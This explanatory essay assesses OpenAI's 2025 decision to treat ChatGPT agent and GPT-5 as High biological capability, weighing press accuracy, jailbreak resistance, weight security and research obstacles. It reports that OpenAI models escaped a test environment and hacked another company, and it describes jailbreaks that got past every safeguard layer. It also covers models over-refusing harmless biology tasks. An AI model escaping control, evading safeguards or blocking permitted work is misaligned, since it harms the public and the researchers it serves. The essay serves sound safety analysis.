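In August, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, raised a related concern, which Mowshowitz quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025). OpenAI's staff had indicated that the company had unreleased models more capable than GPT-5. GPT-5's system card can't reveal the risks of a stronger model that only employees use. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that without transparency requirements, the gap between what companies and outsiders know would keep growing.

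This argument gained weight in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that experts thought the models might have reached a level at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development. The incident involved hacking rather than biology, but OpenAI applies the same framework and makes the final decision in both cases.

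OpenAI can reasonably reply that self-regulation worked in the summer of 2025, since the company took an expensive precaution that no regulator had demanded. Governments have since become more involved. OpenAI must now comply with AI laws in California and the European Union, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes how the US government restricted access to both GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 in mid-2026. Transformer's description of "minimal regulation" is therefore less accurate than it was. But OpenAI still decides for itself whether to treat a model as High in biology.

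### What the press got wrong

Some news coverage presented OpenAI's precaution as a finding about what the model could do. In Fortune's July 2025 article, Nolan wrote that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, and the headline said the agent "has the ability" to aid bioweapon development. OpenAI had written only that it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability." Nolan reported further down that the company was being precautionary and lacked definitive evidence, so the article would have misled only readers who stopped after the opening.

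Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) was more careful. It wrote that OpenAI was "treating" the model as High because it could "potentially" help a novice, though it did not mention the lack of definitive evidence. Its example of the harm a novice might cause, designing a virus, is misleading because the High threshold covers only known threats.

Other outlets, such as IBTimes UK in *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*, wrote that OpenAI had "classified" the agent as High. Readers could easily mistake this wording for a test result, but OpenAI's staff used it first. Barak and Gu both called the agent the first model they had "classified" as High. Gu explained that the label could apply "even if risk isn't certain," but a short headline is likely to omit that qualification.

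The mistake was still appearing in July 2026, when The Decoder wrote that OpenAI had flagged GPT-5 as high-risk because the model "could help" people with limited education create biological hazards. In 2025, OpenAI had publicly explained that it mainly wanted to be ready for more capable updates.

### Had OpenAI shown that its safeguards were enough?

Stein-Perlman reviewed ChatGPT agent for AI Lab Watch about a week after its release. He rated OpenAI's work about as good as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, and better than any other AI company's. He agreed that the agent might have High biological capability, but thought OpenAI had never ruled out the same capability in o3.

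He thought the weakest part of OpenAI's argument was the assumption that users couldn't persistently jailbreak the system. OpenAI's tests showed that its training and monitor stopped most dangerous answers, but sophisticated users might get past them much more often than the average test prompt did. He also doubted that bans would work, since a banned user could open another account. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities and OpenAI had fixed them, but readers couldn't tell from this how hard it would be to find the next one.

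After GPT-5 came out, Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and Anthropic had given fairly good evidence that their safeguards were hard to break, but "not a full valid safety case." A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI had described such an argument and measured several of its safeguards, but had not published how often a determined attacker would get past all of them or how long the attacker could continue.

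Mowshowitz was more reassured by the GPT-5 results. He wrote that the red teamers' success rates would be too high if attackers had unlimited independent attempts, but he considered them fairly good if failed attempts raised flags and attackers couldn't easily create new accounts. He also liked that an attack getting past one layer could still trigger another, giving OpenAI a chance to repair the first.

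Much of the disagreement depends on how easily someone can return after a ban. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success and OpenAI bans an account after 20 attempts. An attacker would have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once with one account, and about an 87% chance with ten. OpenAI said it tried to stop banned users from coming back, but it didn't publish how often it succeeded.

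UK AISI found a jailbreak that evaded every layer of GPT-5's safeguards, which showed that Stein-Perlman was right to question the assumption about persistent jailbreaks. OpenAI said that in practice anyone developing it would have triggered many flags and eventually been banned, which is what Mowshowitz was relying on. UK AISI tested with account bans switched off, so it couldn't confirm OpenAI's claim.

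Reports about other tests and real users raised similar doubts. *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* (Abdullahi) describes an October 2025 NBC News investigation that showed people could still manipulate OpenAI's models into giving dangerous instructions. The Wall Street Journal's July 2026 investigation of dangerous answers ChatGPT gave to real users was the most direct look back at the summer of 2025. According to Pearl, it drew on policy advisers, weapons researchers, and current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI. OpenAI responded that it could identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information.

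Stein-Perlman also questioned whether companies kept their safeguards running all the time. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. That lapse isn't evidence against OpenAI, but in 2025 UK AISI had found a related weakness in OpenAI's system that could let harmful content through without triggering moderation.

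### Did OpenAI test GPT-5 hard enough?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the capability tests. OpenAI had just released open-weight models much weaker than GPT-5, after training a version to be as capable as possible in biology to see how dangerous someone else could make it. OpenAI ran many of the same biology tests on GPT-5 but didn't make an equivalent version of it. In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted, Adler wrote that this might be one reason OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" about GPT-5.

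OpenAI had good reason to treat the models differently, because anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, while GPT-5's users can reach it only through OpenAI. Mowshowitz understood this distinction but still wanted OpenAI to run the test, at the latest before letting customers train their own versions of GPT-5.

The test would also have helped OpenAI plan for theft, because anyone who stole GPT-5's weights could do the same training. It might have reduced the uncertainty behind the designation too. A low score after the extra training would have been stronger evidence that GPT-5 was below the High threshold than a low score from the ordinary or helpful-only model. A high score would have made the precautionary designation easier to justify, though it wouldn't have shown that novices could make a weapon.

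Mowshowitz also thought OpenAI should have focused its dangerous-capability testing on gpt-5-thinking-pro, the most powerful setting. This criticism applies less to biology than to some other areas, because OpenAI did run its biology tests on that setting.

### How well protected were the models from theft?

Stein-Perlman considered theft of a model a bigger problem than misuse through ChatGPT or the API. Attackers can already use open-weight models and models with weak safeguards, so a company mainly has to ensure that its own product doesn't help them much more. If misuse became serious, the company could also stop offering the model widely, but it would have no such control over a stolen copy.

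In his July review, he complained that the system card didn't make clear whether the "associated safeguards" OpenAI had activated included the security controls its framework requires. He thought OpenAI probably believed it was meeting its High security standard. But the standard was so vague that even if OpenAI had explicitly claimed to meet it, outsiders could hardly have disproved the claim.

In August, he compared four companies using a scale from the research institute RAND that runs from SL1 to SL5. Roughly, SL2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, SL3 should stop organized criminals and insiders, and SL5 should withstand the most capable governments. He thought SL3 was appropriate for the models available then, because criminals might steal one and publish it.

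| Company | What it said about security | Stein-Perlman's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Protected against most attackers, including organized criminals, but its standard excluded many insiders | Adequate if true, but the exclusion was dubious |
| OpenAI | Had "sufficiently minimized" the risks, without saying which attackers it could stop | Probably slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Had reached SL2 | Credible but inadequate |
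| xAI | Could stop a motivated attacker not backed by a government | Very implausible |

His figure for OpenAI was a guess, and it doesn't show that the company broke its own rules. Because the framework doesn't specify which attackers the controls must stop, OpenAI could have met its standard and still fallen short of SL3. If OpenAI had named the kinds of attackers it was prepared for, as Anthropic did, outsiders would have had a specific claim to assess, and OpenAI wouldn't have had to reveal how the controls worked.

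Stein-Perlman thought extremists with a stolen copy of a 2025 model would increase biological risk only "somewhat," and that almost all of the danger would come from more powerful models. He worried about security at the time mainly because protecting future models from governments would be much harder.

His concern looks more justified after 2026. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation republished in The Straits Times, found that two employees had emailed warnings to top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped testing. The executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep releases on schedule. Outside researchers also found security flaws that OpenAI initially dismissed, though the company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reports.

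These warnings suggest that release schedules could override security concerns at OpenAI, which makes its unsupported assurances from 2025 less convincing. But the warnings came well after the two designations, and they don't show that anyone could have stolen ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.

### Was the danger exaggerated?

Some people suspect AI companies of exaggerating their models' dangers to make the models sound more powerful. Mowshowitz could see why someone might say this of Anthropic, but he didn't find it plausible of OpenAI. He didn't explain why, and OpenAI also benefits when people think its models are powerful.

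The burdens that came with the designation are better evidence against the marketing theory. OpenAI had to block some harmless answers, introduce extra checks for developers and put the release through a formal safeguards review. It also repeatedly said that it had no definitive evidence of the capability, which advertising would not normally emphasize. None of this rules out a commercial motive, but the company could have promoted its models much more easily in other ways.

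A commenter on Mowshowitz's review suspected the opposite, that the safeguards might be "safety-washing" and wouldn't stop anyone moderately determined. The later tests suggest otherwise for biology. Hired experts with PhDs needed many hours to get practically useful answers out of GPT-5, and OpenAI's monitor would have blocked those answers. Other safeguards were easier to break. Within about a day of GPT-5's launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator boasted about using jailbroken copies to generate malware.

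Biologists were more divided about the danger itself. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), another republished New York Times report, says an AI company hired David Relman in the summer of 2025 to test an unreleased chatbot. Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, was horrified when the chatbot told him how to plan a massacre.

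Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai who once worked in a Defense Department laboratory, was more skeptical. In Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, he compared viruses to complex machines. He was one of several scientists who cautioned that chatbots alone don't make biological weapons easy to produce, because creating a viable virus takes specialized knowledge, equipment and repeated hands-on work. Relman and Palacios could both be right, since a chatbot may give an expert frightening advice that a novice still can't carry out.

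AI developers made a similar point in their own defense. According to GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, they said that the published examples didn't "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm, that many of the tests used older models, and that newer models would refuse the most serious requests. This defense is consistent with treating models as High, because it concerned particular answers, while a High designation covers everything a model could do for a novice if its safeguards were removed.

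Pearl was skeptical for another reason, arguing that reliable books were probably still more dangerous than AI models. In one case, members of the extremist group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used them in an attack. Pearl thought a good book would probably have helped them just as much. OpenAI's definition already accounts for this objection by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021, which include books.

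The skeptics' best evidence is the 2026 laboratory trial, in which AI gave novices no clear advantage on the core tasks. The skeptics may have been right that the 2025 models posed little danger, but OpenAI had to decide on the designations before it had these results.

### Did the restrictions get in the way of research?

Most of the available complaints and measurements date from 2026 and concern later models, so they show the policy's later effects rather than how ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 affected scientists in 2025. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a diabetes researcher complained that GPT-6 Astra paused for an extra check on every turn and sometimes blocked harmless requests. Another user wanted help polishing a manuscript that was already written.

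Similar filters at Anthropic have interrupted people who weren't doing science. Kaj Sotala, commenting on Stein-Perlman's August article, described asking Claude how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The chat shut down mid-sentence, and he suspected the genetically engineered characters in his story had set off the biology filter.

Larger tests gave different results on how common such mistakes are. LatchBio tested AI agents, in 16 combinations of model and software, on 61 routine tasks and 46 that concealed a hazard. Many of the combinations refused the routine tasks at least as often as the hazardous ones. But when SecureBio asked models harmless biology questions, almost every model answered almost all of them, and the most cautious answered 75%. The questions they refused were usually close to a dangerous subject.

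One possible explanation is that an agent has many more chances to trigger a filter. If a filter wrongly blocked 1% of harmless steps, a person asking one question would rarely notice, but an agent completing 50 steps would be blocked at least once about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If this explanation is right, the restrictions may be a minor nuisance for someone who asks occasional questions but a serious obstacle for a laboratory that wants to automate its work.

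Some errors are probably unavoidable. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher, told NBC News that it is extremely difficult to build a chatbot that can always distinguish a student researching how viruses spread from a terrorist planning an attack. OpenAI's main response has been to vet users rather than judge them only by their questions. Trusted access for defenders is the first of five parts of its 2026 biodefense plan.

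That helps a vaccine company or a government laboratory much more than a scientist who pays for a personal account. One user on the forum said most life scientists used ChatGPT through paid personal accounts, and that funding and administrative problems kept small laboratories from getting institutional access. OpenAI's free academic plan now helps some of these laboratories, but only in the United States.
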